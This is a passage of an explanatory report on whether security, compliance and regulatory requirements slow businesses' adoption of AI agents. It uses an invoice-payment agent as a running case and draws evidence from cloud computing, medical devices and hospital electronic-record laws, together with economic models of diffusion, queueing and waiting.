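# Do security and compliance requirements slow the spread of AI agents? Evidence from cloud computing and earlier business technologies

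## What assurance requirements are and how they could slow adoption

An assurance requirement is a demand for evidence that a system is secure, lawful or reliable before anyone may use it. Customers, auditors, insurers and regulators make such demands of business software, including cloud computing and now AI agents, which act inside a company's systems instead of only answering questions. Forecasts of how fast agents will spread therefore depend partly on how much these demands delay adoption or lead companies to scale back their plans. The history of earlier technologies is the main source of evidence on both effects.

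### A request to automate invoices

The finance director of a manufacturer with a few thousand suppliers and a small accounts-payable team might want an AI agent to read each incoming invoice, match it to the purchase order, check the supplier's bank details and send the money. Software companies already sell such agents. *Autonomous Finance*, a product page from the German business-software company SAP, lists an agent that takes payment requests from documents and emails and initiates the payments.

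Before the agent handles a real payment, people outside the finance department review the request. The security team usually sees it early and assesses the vendor, which here means the company that sells the agent, not the suppliers the manufacturer pays. A presentation from the IIA, the professional body of internal auditors, describes one version of the process. After the request enters the procurement system, a first check estimates the inherent risk, which is the risk before safeguards are considered. The reviewers then collect what the vendor has put on its security portal, the vendor fills in a questionnaire, and an analyst finalizes the assessment. In this version, AI agents do most of the preparatory work, and the analyst has a draft to review within minutes once all the information is in, but a vendor that takes three weeks to complete the questionnaire still delays the manufacturer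 by three weeks.

The analyst will probably also ask for the vendor's SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's security controls. The vendor can choose to have the report also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Corpay, a payments company, advises buyers to check which categories a report covers. Many vendors' reports cover only security. This is legitimate, but a customer who plans to send invoices, bank details and payment instructions through the system has reason to ask why processing integrity is missing.

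The lawyers and privacy staff then ask who bears the loss if the agent pays a forged invoice, and whether the vendor may keep the invoices or train a model on them. Some of the suppliers are sole traders, whose names and account numbers are personal data, so the privacy staff will also want to know where the vendor stores this data and for how long.

If the company is a bank, a government supervisor also oversees how it reviews vendors. *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies issued in 2023, says that a bank remains fully responsible for work it hands to an outside firm. It lists what a bank typically examines before signing: the vendor's finances, experience, staff, legal compliance, information security, resilience and incident handling, along with any SOC reports and certifications. If a vendor has a short history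 or will not share what the bank asks for, the bank may look for other evidence, add its own controls, or consider a different vendor. A young agent company can therefore lose a sale even if nobody has forbidden the purchase.

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" following an executive order. Under the framework (OCC, 2026), examiners may judge risk by the consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's own example, which is close to the invoice case, a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory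 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a bank may reassess a use case after any material change, and revisit its privacy analysis when the model, provider, data or purpose changes. Vendors often replace their AI models, so a bank that followed this closely could end up reviewing the same invoice agent several times.

### Who imposes a requirement, and how hard it binds

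Most of what the manufacturer's staff ask for is a *contractual demand*. The customer sets it, and the only penalty for a vendor that doesn't meet it is a lost sale. The customer can also waive it, and a finance director with enough standing can sometimes get this done. Insurers impose requirements in much the same way, through the terms of a policy.

In American business, an *attestation* is an independent accountant's report giving an opinion on what a company says about its own controls. Standards bodies use the word more broadly. For NIST, the US standards agency, it means any issued statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met, including a supplier's own declaration. According to a note to the international definition, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, such a statement does not by itself amount to a contractual or legal guarantee. SOC 2 is voluntary,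 according to TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)*, and a vendor breaks no law by going without it. An attestation is mandatory only when a contract or rule requires one.

*Certification* also comes from an independent body. StandardsPortal, a reference site on standards, describes it as third-party attestation about products, processes or persons, so in the broad vocabulary it is one kind of attestation. In business use it is useful to distinguish the two, because a buyer can check a certificate in a minute or so, while someone has to read an attestation report. A company that satisfies ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, gets a certificate. According to arc42's *SOC 2*, a SOC 2 examination produces a report and no certificate.

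*Regulator guidance* is a supervisor's published statement of how existing rules apply to a technology, without creating a new law. Formally, it has little binding force. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the revised guidance on mathematical models issued with two other agencies in April 2026, states that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. The November framework for examiners sets no enforceable standards either, according to Morrison Foerster. Banks may still treat such texts as rules. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies have acknowledged that readers took the 2023 guidance on outside firms as discouraging deals with newer and more innovative vendors. The agencies proposed a looser replacement in September 2026, also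 non-binding, and extended the comment deadline to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

The strictest assurance requirements are laws, some of which require companies to check their systems. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, read Vietnam's law on artificial intelligence as requiring verification before deployment. The law took effect in March 2026, classes AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, and gives companies until September 2027 to comply. A stricter requirement is *authorization*, the formal permission an authority must give before anyone may use a system for a given purpose, as with a new medicine. Companies can carry out their own checks at their own speed, but if they need authorization they must also wait for the authority's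 decision.

These categories overlap in practice, and older laws often have the same effect as newer ones. Tuan and Sanyal tested an agent that screened new customers for money-laundering risk at a Vietnamese commercial bank. It ran in shadow mode, alongside the real process and without power to act. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnam's money-laundering law, the bank is responsible for a missed match, not the vendor. A bank in that position will demand evidence about an agent whether or not any rule mentions AI.

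### Cloud computing, AI agents and two measures of spread

Cloud computing means renting computing over a network from a provider whose machines serve many customers. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) lists five characteristics: customers obtain the service on demand without the provider's help, reach it over a network, share pooled resources, scale up and down quickly, and have their use metered. It also separates three levels of service: finished applications, a platform on which customers run their own applications, and basic processing and storage. Customers generally do not know exactly where their data is stored, which tends to worry security analysts. *Digitalization, Cloud Computing, and Innovation in U.S. Businesses* (2022), a working paper from the US government's science-statistics center, stresses that the cloud replaces a large capital purchase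 with a pay-as-you-go service. A department can therefore start paying a small monthly charge without asking the committee that approves new servers, and so perhaps without a security review.

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes a sequence of actions through software tools with limited human direction. The invoice agent opens an email, queries the purchasing database, compares two figures, decides whether a discrepancy matters, and calls the bank's payment system. A reviewer of a cloud service mainly asks who can access the data and whether the service will stay up. A reviewer of an agent must also ask what it will do with an invoice that nobody thought to test, which is a harder question.

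*Adoption* is the share of firms that use a technology at all. *Depth of use* is how much of a firm's work runs on the technology and how sensitive that work is; for agents, it also includes how freely they may act. Surveys tend to measure adoption because it is easy to ask about. The 2017 survey of American businesses behind *Digitalization, Cloud Computing, and Innovation in U.S. Businesses* had separate questions on cloud services for security, servers, storage, collaboration, data analysis, billing and customer relations. The paper counts a firm as a user if it bought any of them, so a bakery with a shared folder counts the same as an insurer with its claims database on rented servers.

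Tuan and Sanyal divide agents' freedom to act into four levels. At the first, the agent suggests actions and a person approves each one. At the second, the agent draws up a plan and a person approves it. At the third, the agent acts within set limits and refers doubtful cases to a person. At the fourth, it acts alone within its limits and reports afterwards. They propose that each step up should require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. If reviewers do this, requirements will limit the depth of adoption most.

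The manufacturer's security team could easily let the agent code invoices and prepare payments but require a person to release any payment above a threshold. Zip, which sells procurement software, recommends roughly this split, with human approval before large payments and only after-the-fact review for invoice coding. If a survey then asked whether the manufacturer uses AI agents, it would truthfully answer yes. The requirement would not have prevented adoption, but it would have reduced the depth of use and perhaps eliminated most of the savings the finance director had hoped for.

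### What "materially slowed" has to mean

A requirement slowed a technology's adoption if fewer firms used the technology at a given time than would have without the requirement. Let *A₁(t)* be the share of firms using the technology at time *t* with the requirement in place, and *A₀(t)* the share that would have used it at that time without the requirement. The effect of the requirement is *A₁(t) − A₀(t)*. The same subtraction works for depth of use. The main difficulty is estimating *A₀*, the counterfactual, because it can't be observed. A requirement may delay the start of adoption, slow its rise or lower its final level. The effect is "material" if it is large enough to change a forecast, which a two-month delay over a ten-year spread would not be.

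Describing what would happen without the requirement takes care, because the finance director would still fear forged invoices if the questionnaire were abolished. Some companies would go ahead faster, but others would run informal checks that take just as long, or hold off because no outsider had vouched for the vendor. A requirement could even speed up adoption by making unfamiliar vendors easier to trust, so both the direction and the size of the effect are open questions.

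A security review delays a project only if the project would have gone live sooner without it. Suppose the invoice agent spends ten weeks in review while the IT department spends the same ten weeks connecting it to a twenty-year-old accounting system. Without the review, the agent would go live on the same day, so the review is not the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would speed things up. Counting delayed projects can therefore overstate the effect of reviews. It can also understate the effect, because it misses companies that expected a difficult review and never filed a request. And if a review stopped an agent that would have paid a fraudster, a comparison with what would have happened without the review has to include the fraud and whatever the board would have done to the program afterwards.

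Survey complaints are also limited evidence that requirements slow adoption. A manager who ticks "security and compliance" on a list of barriers is reporting an obstacle, not necessarily saying that the company would have adopted the technology without it. The answer also doesn't separate fear of a breach from irritation at the paperwork, and removing the requirement would remove only the paperwork. Companies far into a rollout may complain the most, because they have met obstacles that companies with no interest in the technology have never had to consider.

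Late guidance alone doesn't explain why banks adopt a technology slowly, because their duties under general rules already applied before the guidance arrived. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must address the risks of generative and agentic AI even though regulators have signaled that definitive guidance is impractical while the technology changes so fast. A bank might wait for guidance or go ahead under the general rules. Supervisors also often write about a technology because banks have already adopted it, in which case a jump in use around the date of the guidance shows that the regulator was responding to the market.

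### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences is one way to estimate what would have happened without a rule. It compares the change in a group affected by the rule with the change in a similar group that was not. In a made-up example, country A passes a law requiring banks to get a permit before an agent may send payments, and its neighbor, country B, does not.

| Share of banks using payment agents | Before the law | Two years later | Change |
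|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (permit law) | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Country B (no law) | 15% | 45% | +30 points |

The method estimates the law's effect by subtracting the other country's change from country A's, which gives 15 − 30, or −15 points. Looking only at country A would miss this effect, because use still rose there. Comparing the two countries only at the end would give a gap of 10 points, which is too small because A began ahead.

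That figure assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law, A's share would have risen by as many points as B's. Researchers can check whether the two shares moved together before the law, but not whether they would have kept doing so without it. The assumption is fragile for new technologies because adoption tends to start slowly, speed up and then flatten out. If A had stood at 80% and B at 40%, researchers shouldn't expect equal gains. The assumption may also fail if legislators acted because A's banks were adopting unusually fast. The law can also spill over into B. A vendor that sells in both countries may build a single product to satisfy the stricter law, in which case B's banks wait for it too and the comparison understates the law's effect.

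The subtraction also removes any effect that the two groups share. Customers in both countries send security questionnaires and ask for audit reports, so the effect of those demands on adoption cancels out, and the estimate covers only what the permit law added. This is a serious limitation because contractual demands are the most common kind of requirement, and they came from thousands of customers with no single start date.

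No single kind of evidence covers the whole question. Simple models can show how large an effect a review of a given length would have if their assumptions held. Natural experiments compare places or firms that came under a rule with similar ones that did not. They come closest to showing what would have happened without the rule, but they cover privacy and litigation rules better than customers' demands. Surveys record what managers believed was stopping them, and audit records show how common and how costly assurance evidence became. Comparing adoption statistics with the dates of guidance can at least disprove false claims that banks were not adopting a technology. Case histories of strict and loose regimes explain in detail how requirements affected adoption, but usually in cases that someone found remarkable enough to write up. The evidence on AI agents covers a short period and consists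 mostly of surveys, interviews and usage data from companies that are still deciding how much to let agents do.

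## What simple models predict

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. Few firms use them at first, then use grows quickly, and growth slows as fewer non-users remain. An assurance requirement can delay adoption, slow its growth or reduce the share of firms that eventually adopt.

### The S-shaped curve

The economist Zvi Griliches developed this approach by studying American farmers' switch to hybrid corn, which began in the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to adoption data from states and smaller crop districts. He could then summarize the differences among these areas with three numbers: the date adoption began, its speed and its final level. A delay makes the start date later, a slowdown reduces the speed, and a ceiling lowers the final level.

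Parts of Iowa planted 10 percent of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, but parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) attributed the delay to the supply of seed rather than to Alabama's farmers. Breeders had to develop hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s because seed companies had gone first to the largest markets. Banks could adopt AI agents late for a similar reason if few vendors have prepared the evidence that banks ask for.

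The final level of adoption depended on profit. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but only about 30 to 60 percent in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where they were profitable only on better or irrigated land. A review that adds a fixed cost to every project should similarly make small projects unprofitable and hardly affect large ones. Griliches also warned that poor corn land and poor farmers so often went together that it was hard to tell which had slowed adoption. It is also hard to tell what slows adoption at banks, which tend to have both strict supervisors and old computer systems.

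The sociologist Everett Rogers popularized the S-curve in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which sorts adopters by how early they act, from "innovators" to "laggards". The logistic version has this formula:

*F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))*

Here *F(t)* is the share of firms using the technology at time *t*, in years. *K* is the ceiling, *r* sets the speed, and *t₀* is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half of *K*. The constant *e* is about 2.718.

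With *K* = 1, *r* = 1.2 a year and *t₀* = 2 years, adoption starts at *F(0)* = 1 / (1 + e^2.4), or about 8 percent, and reaches half of all firms at year 2. A requirement that delays everything by half a year moves the 50 percent point to year 2.5. A requirement that halves *r* but leaves the starting level at 8 percent moves it to year 4, because the starting level depends only on *r* times *t₀*, and 0.6 × 4 equals 1.2 × 2. If the requirement instead caps adoption at 60 percent, with *r* and *t₀* unchanged, adoption is 30 percent at year 2 and never passes 60 percent.

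| Share of firms using the technology | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 8% | 23% | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| Half-year delay | 5% | 14% | 35% | 86% | 99% |
| Slowdown (half the speed) | 8% | 14% | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| Ceiling of 60% | 5% | 14% | 30% | 55% | 60% |

A survey at the end of year 1 would show 14 percent adoption in all three cases with a requirement, so a forecaster with only that survey could not tell whether the requirement would delay adoption by half a year or permanently exclude two-fifths of firms. The size of the effect also depends heavily on when it is measured. The half-year delay lowers adoption by 15 percentage points in year 2, 6 points in year 4 and almost nothing in year 6.

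The same curve can describe depth of use, which usually lags behind adoption. For example, almost no farmer planted a whole corn crop with hybrid seed the first time. The manufacturer's rule that a person must release large payments would put a low ceiling on the depth-of-use curve without changing the adoption curve.

In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed that the curve has this shape because the timing of a first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. He tested the idea on eleven products. *The Bass Model*, a teaching text, gives the rate at which remaining customers buy as *p* + *q* × (the share of eventual buyers who already own the product). Here *p* stands for innovation, meaning purchases that do not depend on what others do, and *q* stands for imitation. If *p* is zero, the result is the logistic curve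 with *r* = *q*.

In this model, a requirement that affects only the pioneers delays everyone. With made-up values of *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.4 a year, half of the eventual buyers have bought after about 6.3 years. If *p* is halved and *q* stays the same, this takes about 8.1 years, because the imitators have fewer early users to copy.

### Review as a queue

Suppose the manufacturer's security team can clear 10 requests a month and receives 15. The backlog grows by 5 a month, so after a year 60 requests are waiting. A new request then waits six months while the team clears the 60 ahead of it, even though each review takes no more work than before. *Input and output curves*, a set of teaching notes, shows how to read the backlog and the wait from a chart with one line for total requests received and another for total requests cleared. The vertical gap between the lines is the backlog (here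 180 − 120 = 60), and the horizontal gap is the wait.

When the team is overloaded, adoption follows a straight line instead of an S-curve, because only 10 projects a month get through however fast demand grows. If the company doubled the team's capacity to 20 a month, the backlog would shrink by only 5 a month and take another year to disappear. Exempting a third of the requests, perhaps those that involve no payments or personal data, would cut new requests to 10 a month and immediately stop the backlog from growing, but anyone joining the line would still wait six months.

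A simple rule estimates the average wait for a team that keeps up with its work. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* gives it as *L = λW*, where *L* is the average number of items in the system, *λ* is the arrival rate, and *W* is the average time each item spends there. A team with 30 open requests and 10 new ones a month therefore takes three months per request on average. The rule describes long-run averages, so it misleads for the overloaded team. Dividing its 60 open requests by 15 new ones a month suggests a wait of four months, but the newest request will wait six.

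Even a team with spare capacity has a queue, because requests arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer than others. In the simplest textbook model, the average time from filing to approval is 1 / (μ − λ), where μ is the number of requests the team can clear in a month and λ is the number it receives. If the team can clear 10 requests a month, approval takes half a month on average when it receives 8 and two months when it receives 9.5. So a fairly small rise in requests for agents could quadruple the wait at a team that had been coping well.

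### Reviews that run before or beside other work

Suppose a company's security review of an invoice-processing agent takes three months and connecting the agent to the accounting system takes nine. If the lawyers won't sign a contract until the review is over, and integration can't start without a contract, the project takes twelve months, and removing the review saves three. If both start on the same day, the project takes nine months with or without the review. In general, the total time is the sum of the two when they run in sequence and the longer of the two when they run in parallel. A survey of how long security reviews take would record three months in both cases, so it wouldn't show how much the review delayed the project.

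In real projects, a review can delay the launch even if it runs alongside the integration work. For example, a reviewer might discover in month three that the agent can both change a supplier's bank details and pay that supplier. The developers would then have to redo two months of work.

A review that causes no delay now can also start to cause one when other work speeds up. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a post on the newsletter aleximas, gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for code reviews. If coding agents cut the manufacturer's integration work from nine months to two, the three-month parallel review would set the launch date, and removing it would save a month. Forecasters who rely on past experience with slow integration projects could therefore underestimate how much reviews will matter for agents.

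### How assurance can speed up adoption

All of this treats a requirement as a cost. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) leads to the opposite prediction. It analyzes markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, using the example of used cars ("lemons" are bad ones). Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Buyers with enough money should therefore end up with every car. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. A lower price drives out the better of the remaining cars and creates the same problem again, so no car sells at any price.

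Akerlof lists several institutions that help when buyers can't judge quality, including guarantees, brand names, licensing and certification. An auditor's report on a software vendor could do the same. Suppose half of all agent vendors are careful and half are careless, and a company's finance director can't tell which is which. A careful vendor's agent is worth $100,000 to the company, and a careless vendor's agent costs it $150,000 in misdirected payments. The company would lose an average of $25,000 per purchase, so the director buys nothing. Now suppose 90 percent of careful vendors and 20 percent of careless ones can obtain an auditor's report. About 82 percent of the vendors with a report are careful, and the company would gain an average of about $55,000 by buying from one of them. Requiring the report leads the company to buy an agent it would otherwise have refused.

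The effect depends on how well the report separates good vendors from careless ones. If 90 percent of careless vendors can also get a report, the director again loses $25,000 on average, and the vendors have paid for audits that give buyers little information. With these figures, auditors must turn away at least 40 percent of careless vendors for buying to make sense.

Medical devices offer some evidence, since American regulators have required more testing than European ones. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American requirements and concluded that Europe could benefit from more testing. A 2016 version of the paper estimated that Europe could gain 20 percent from more testing and that, without information from tests, risk would severely inhibit use. Both estimates depend partly on a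 model of the market.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers (2023) found that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened its requirements for certain types of medical device, both the quantity and the quality of new technologies rose compared with other types, especially among small and inexperienced firms. This is compatible with the previous result, because testing can make doctors more willing to use the devices on the market and also discourage companies from inventing new ones. If the same holds for AI agents, assurance requirements would help buyers trust the remaining vendors but give buyers fewer vendors to choose from.

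### The value of waiting

A company may also delay investing because it doesn't know what the requirements will be. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) is the standard treatment of such decisions. If a company can't recover the money it invests and will soon know more, being able to wait is valuable, and the company loses that value by investing now.

Suppose the invoice agent would save the manufacturer $150,000 over its life and cost $100,000 to integrate. Under a strict but settled rule that adds $40,000 in compliance costs, the company gains $10,000 from the project and has no reason to wait. Now suppose a regulator will decide in a year, with equal odds, between no extra requirement and one that costs $80,000. The average compliance cost is still $40,000, so the company would gain $10,000 on average by going ahead now. But it can also wait a year and give up $10,000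 in savings. If the decision is lenient, it goes ahead and gains $40,000. If the decision is harsh, it drops the project and gains nothing. The company therefore gains $20,000 on average by waiting, so it waits.

In this example, an unclear rule delays a project that a strict rule with the same average cost would have let through. But clarity helps only if the company can afford to comply, since a settled requirement costing $80,000 would have ended the project. Waiting also has little value when a customer can cancel a service at the end of the month, because the customer has little money to lose. This is one reason to expect less waiting with a simple cloud subscription than with an agent connected to the company's accounts.

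Stokey's *Wait-and-See* (2013) models such waiting over time. In the model, a firm expects a one-time tax change but doesn't know the new rate. It stops investing for a while, saves up projects and cash, and invests in a burst once it knows the rate. The burst is larger if the tax turns out to be low. The pause depends on the opportunity still being there later. If rivals could take the same project, firms would race to be first. Nobody else can automate the manufacturer's invoices, so it can wait without losing the project, but a bank that fears losing customers to a rival's agent may not be able to.

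Evidence from medical devices suggests that unclear rules cause delays. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first device of a new kind spent 34 percent longer in the American approval process than the devices that followed, a difference of 7.2 months. The novelty of the technology explained little of this difference. A Smith School of Business summary of the research, *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, attributes much of the delay to confusion among companies and regulators about what evidence to submit and how to judge it. After the FDA published guidance on nine types of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. Some of that fall may reflect the FDA's growing experience, which could also have prompted the guidance. These figures cover only time spent in the approval process,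 so they don't show how many companies put off applying.

Evidence on how companies respond is less clear. Participants in *Stuck in translation*, an interview study of digital health, named both missing rules and complicated rules as major obstacles. In *How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process?*, Kwon, Youtie and colleagues (2022) described earlier research on whether regulatory uncertainty slows innovation as somewhat mixed.

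Companies may also wait for better technology, even when they expect no new rules. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. A system deployed today benefits from only part of later improvements in AI, and the share depends on how easily the firm can swap in new models. Greater uncertainty about those improvements makes waiting and pilots more valuable but doesn't change the value of deploying now. Faster expected progress can also favor waiting, if the installed system would benefit little from it. The paper is theoretical and Tewari works at a venture capital firm, but the model offers a plausible explanation for why some companies have many pilots and few full deployments. An observer could easily attribute the same pattern to security reviews.

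### Telling the mechanisms apart

Companies' internal records would be more useful here than national statistics, because they show requests as well as launches. If reviewers are overloaded, requests pile up and the number of launches stays flat until the company hires more reviewers. If integration is the bottleneck, approved projects sit unfinished and hiring more reviewers does not increase launches. If companies are waiting for a rule, there should be few requests to review, though small pilots may continue.

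Timing can also help show why companies are delaying. If they are waiting for a rule, new requests should pause before the decision and surge after it, mostly for projects with large costs that a company can't recover. Companies waiting for better AI models have no reason to act around that date, and companies in unregulated industries should be waiting for those models too. A surge in launches alone wouldn't show that companies had been waiting for a rule, because a regulator that abolished a review would also release the projects already in the queue.

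A researcher could use a spending threshold to find out whether a review runs before other work or at the same time. If a company reviews only contracts above $50,000, projects just above and below that amount should be similar in most other ways, so the difference in their launch dates approximates the time the review adds. This comparison fails if departments split their purchases to stay under the limit.

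If Akerlof's argument is right, vendors should sell more after obtaining a credible audit report, and little-known vendors should gain the most, since a famous brand already reassures buyers. Sales should also rise among customers who never asked for the report. If the report is only a condition of sale, sales should rise only among customers who require it. But a vendor may have paid for the audit because a large deal was about to close, so researchers need to know whether the audit or the deal came first.

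Telling whether adoption has been slowed or capped mostly takes time. In the worked example, the slowed and capped curves are close in year 4, at 50 and 55 percent. By year 6, the slowed curve has reached 77 percent and is still rising, while the capped one has stopped at 60. Few companies have used AI agents for that long, so there is a better chance of seeing the difference in the longer histories of cloud computing and hospitals' electronic records.

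## Natural experiments with privacy and litigation rules

Electronic medical records, which let hospitals store and exchange patients' histories by computer, date from the 1970s, but by 2005 only 41 percent of US hospitals had a basic system. States had different laws on patient privacy and on evidence in court, so researchers could compare hospitals that faced a rule with hospitals that did not. The European Union's privacy law later allowed a similar comparison for cloud computing. These rules restricted what organizations could do with data or made lawsuits riskier, but none required an auditor's report.

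### State privacy laws and medical records

By 2002 about half the states had privacy laws that covered hospitals. These laws generally required a hospital to get a patient's express permission before disclosing medical information to outsiders. *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2009) found that they reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by more than 24 percent. This is a relative reduction, so if half of hospitals would have adopted without a law, about 38 percent would have done so with one. *State Privacy Rules Reduce Electronic Medical Sharing by 24%* (2009), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, gives the effect as 11 percent per three-year period or 24 percent overall. *Privacy of Digital Health Information* (Miller, 2024), a review of the field, describes the 24 percent as a cut in annual adoption, so the figure is best treated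 as a rough estimate.

The published analysis controls for fixed differences between hospitals, so it relies on what happened when a state's law changed. Miller and Tucker counted 19 such changes after 1996 in their 2008 draft, which covers 2,910 hospitals, and 15 of them weakened privacy protection. The evidence therefore comes mostly from states that relaxed their laws. The University of Virginia (2009), where Miller teaches, reported that adoption rose 21 percent in states that removed their extra rules and 11 percent over the same years in states that kept them.

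The states with hospital privacy laws were larger and richer, and hospitals in rich states may buy more technology anyway, which would hide a negative effect of the laws. Miller and Tucker addressed this with an instrument, which here means something that makes a state more likely to have a privacy law but has no other connection to hospitals' technology. They then used only the differences in laws that the instrument predicts. In the published paper, the instrument was states' political representation, according to Miller, and they still found a significant negative effect.

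The instruments in the 2008 draft were instead the share of residents who had joined the national Do Not Call list, which is meant to stop telemarketing calls, and the state's opposition to a federal standard for drivers' licenses. In that draft, a simple comparison of hospitals in 2005 showed slightly higher adoption in states with privacy laws. The laws appeared to reduce adoption only when the instruments were used, by 27 percent, and that result was only weakly significant. If people who value privacy also tend to distrust computers in hospitals, part of the 27 percent reflects that distrust rather than the law.

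Miller and Tucker attribute this to the laws making it less useful for a hospital to have the same technology as its neighbors. Suppose a records system costs a hospital $10 million, saves it $8 million internally, and is worth another $1 million for each nearby hospital it can exchange records with. The hospital will buy the system once three neighbors have one. If a privacy law makes exchange so cumbersome that it is worth nothing, the hospital will never buy the system, no matter how many neighbors have one. In the Bass model, such a law weakens imitation without affecting the pioneers.

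The data fit this account. In states without a hospital privacy law, one hospital's adoption raised the chance that a neighbor would adopt by about 7 percent. Miller and Tucker found no such effect in states that had one. Neighboring hospitals might buy the same things because they share a prosperous local economy, so the draft relies on features of the neighbors that should affect only the neighbors' own decisions, such as whether they belonged to a chain spread over several regions. Those chains often had old computer systems that were hard to update. Miller and Tucker also used this method to study software that monitors patients in intensive care, whose data hospitals typically never store or share. They found that neighbors' purchases had no effect on adoption of that software. Privacy laws had no statistically significant effect on it either, although that estimate was too imprecise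 to rule out much.

Deven McGraw, who directed a health privacy project, dismissed the study in Computerwoche's *Privacy rules slow adoption of electronic medical records*. She argued that it relied on old data and ignored funding and business value, which hospitals often name as their main considerations. Lasting differences in hospitals' wealth can't explain a change that follows a change in the law, which weakens her objection about funding. That objection would have force if states tended to alter their privacy laws just as hospital funding changed. Tucker told the same outlet that hospitals in strict states often had to pay for filters and access controls before they could install a system. These costs are closer to the effect of a security review on a software project, but the study doesn't separate them from the lost value of exchange.

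### Rules on electronic evidence

Before a trial, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, in a stage called discovery. Electronic records can provide more evidence than paper ones because they also store who opened or changed an entry and when. In one case, surgery left a patient quadriplegic, and the lawsuit at first concerned the surgeon. Then the patient's lawyers obtained the electronic record, and a time stamp in it cast doubt on whether the anesthesiologist had been present throughout.

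Between 1996 and 2007, thirteen states adopted rules on electronic documents in discovery, most of which made such documents easier to obtain. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology*, followed 3,712 hospitals from 1994 to 2007 and compared the change in adoption of electronic records after a state introduced a rule with the change in other states. On average, 3.3 percent of the hospitals without electronic records adopted them each year. A discovery rule lowered that rate by 1.1 percentage points, or one-third. If the reduction lasted ten years, about 20 percent of the hospitals that began without electronic records would adopt them in that time, instead of 29 percent.

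This study is stronger than the one on privacy laws, partly because hospitals had little to do with the rules. Most of the pressure for them came from lawsuits in finance. New York clarified its procedures after a case in which the bank UBS had to pay $29.2 million, partly because it had failed to store data properly. Miller and Tucker also tested false start dates one, two and three years before each rule began, and found no significant drop in adoption. Adoption of financial and business-analysis software, which produces nothing that belongs in a patient's legal record, didn't fall after the rules. Adoption of systems for entering doctors' orders, which do add to that record, fell by about as much as adoption of medical records.

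The yearly reduction stayed about the same in the years after a rule, so it looks like a slowdown rather than a short delay. But ten of the thirteen states adopted their rules in 2006 or 2007, so there are few years of data afterwards. The estimate also includes the effect of publicity, since local medical and legal publications commonly ran articles about the potential costs when a rule came in. Hospital managers may have reacted more to these warnings than to the text of the rule.

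Adoption fell even though these rules made the law clearer. Before a state had a rule, lawyers on both sides often agreed to leave out electronic evidence because it was expensive and nobody knew how to handle it. A clear rule ended that informal arrangement. Approval times for medical devices fell after regulators published guidance, but the hospitals' experience suggests that whether clarity speeds things up depends on what the rule requires.

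The effect also varied in ways that fit a fear of lawsuits. It was about 50 percent larger in states where malpractice payments of the kind electronic records could affect were one standard deviation above average. It was more than twice as large for hospitals with fewer admissions than the median as for other hospitals, for which it wasn't statistically significant. Miller and Tucker suggest that small hospitals lacked the lawyers and computer staff to prepare for discovery requests. Their data left out most small independent hospitals, so the true average effect may be larger. They measured only whether hospitals signed a contract for a system, so a hospital that bought one but kept sensitive matters on paper would count as a full adopter.

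### The GDPR and data in the cloud

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It resembles an assurance requirement more than the American state laws do, because it makes firms document and justify what they do. Depending on the case, a firm must appoint a data protection officer, assess the risks of a project in advance, keep records of how it processes personal data, and report breaches quickly. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater.

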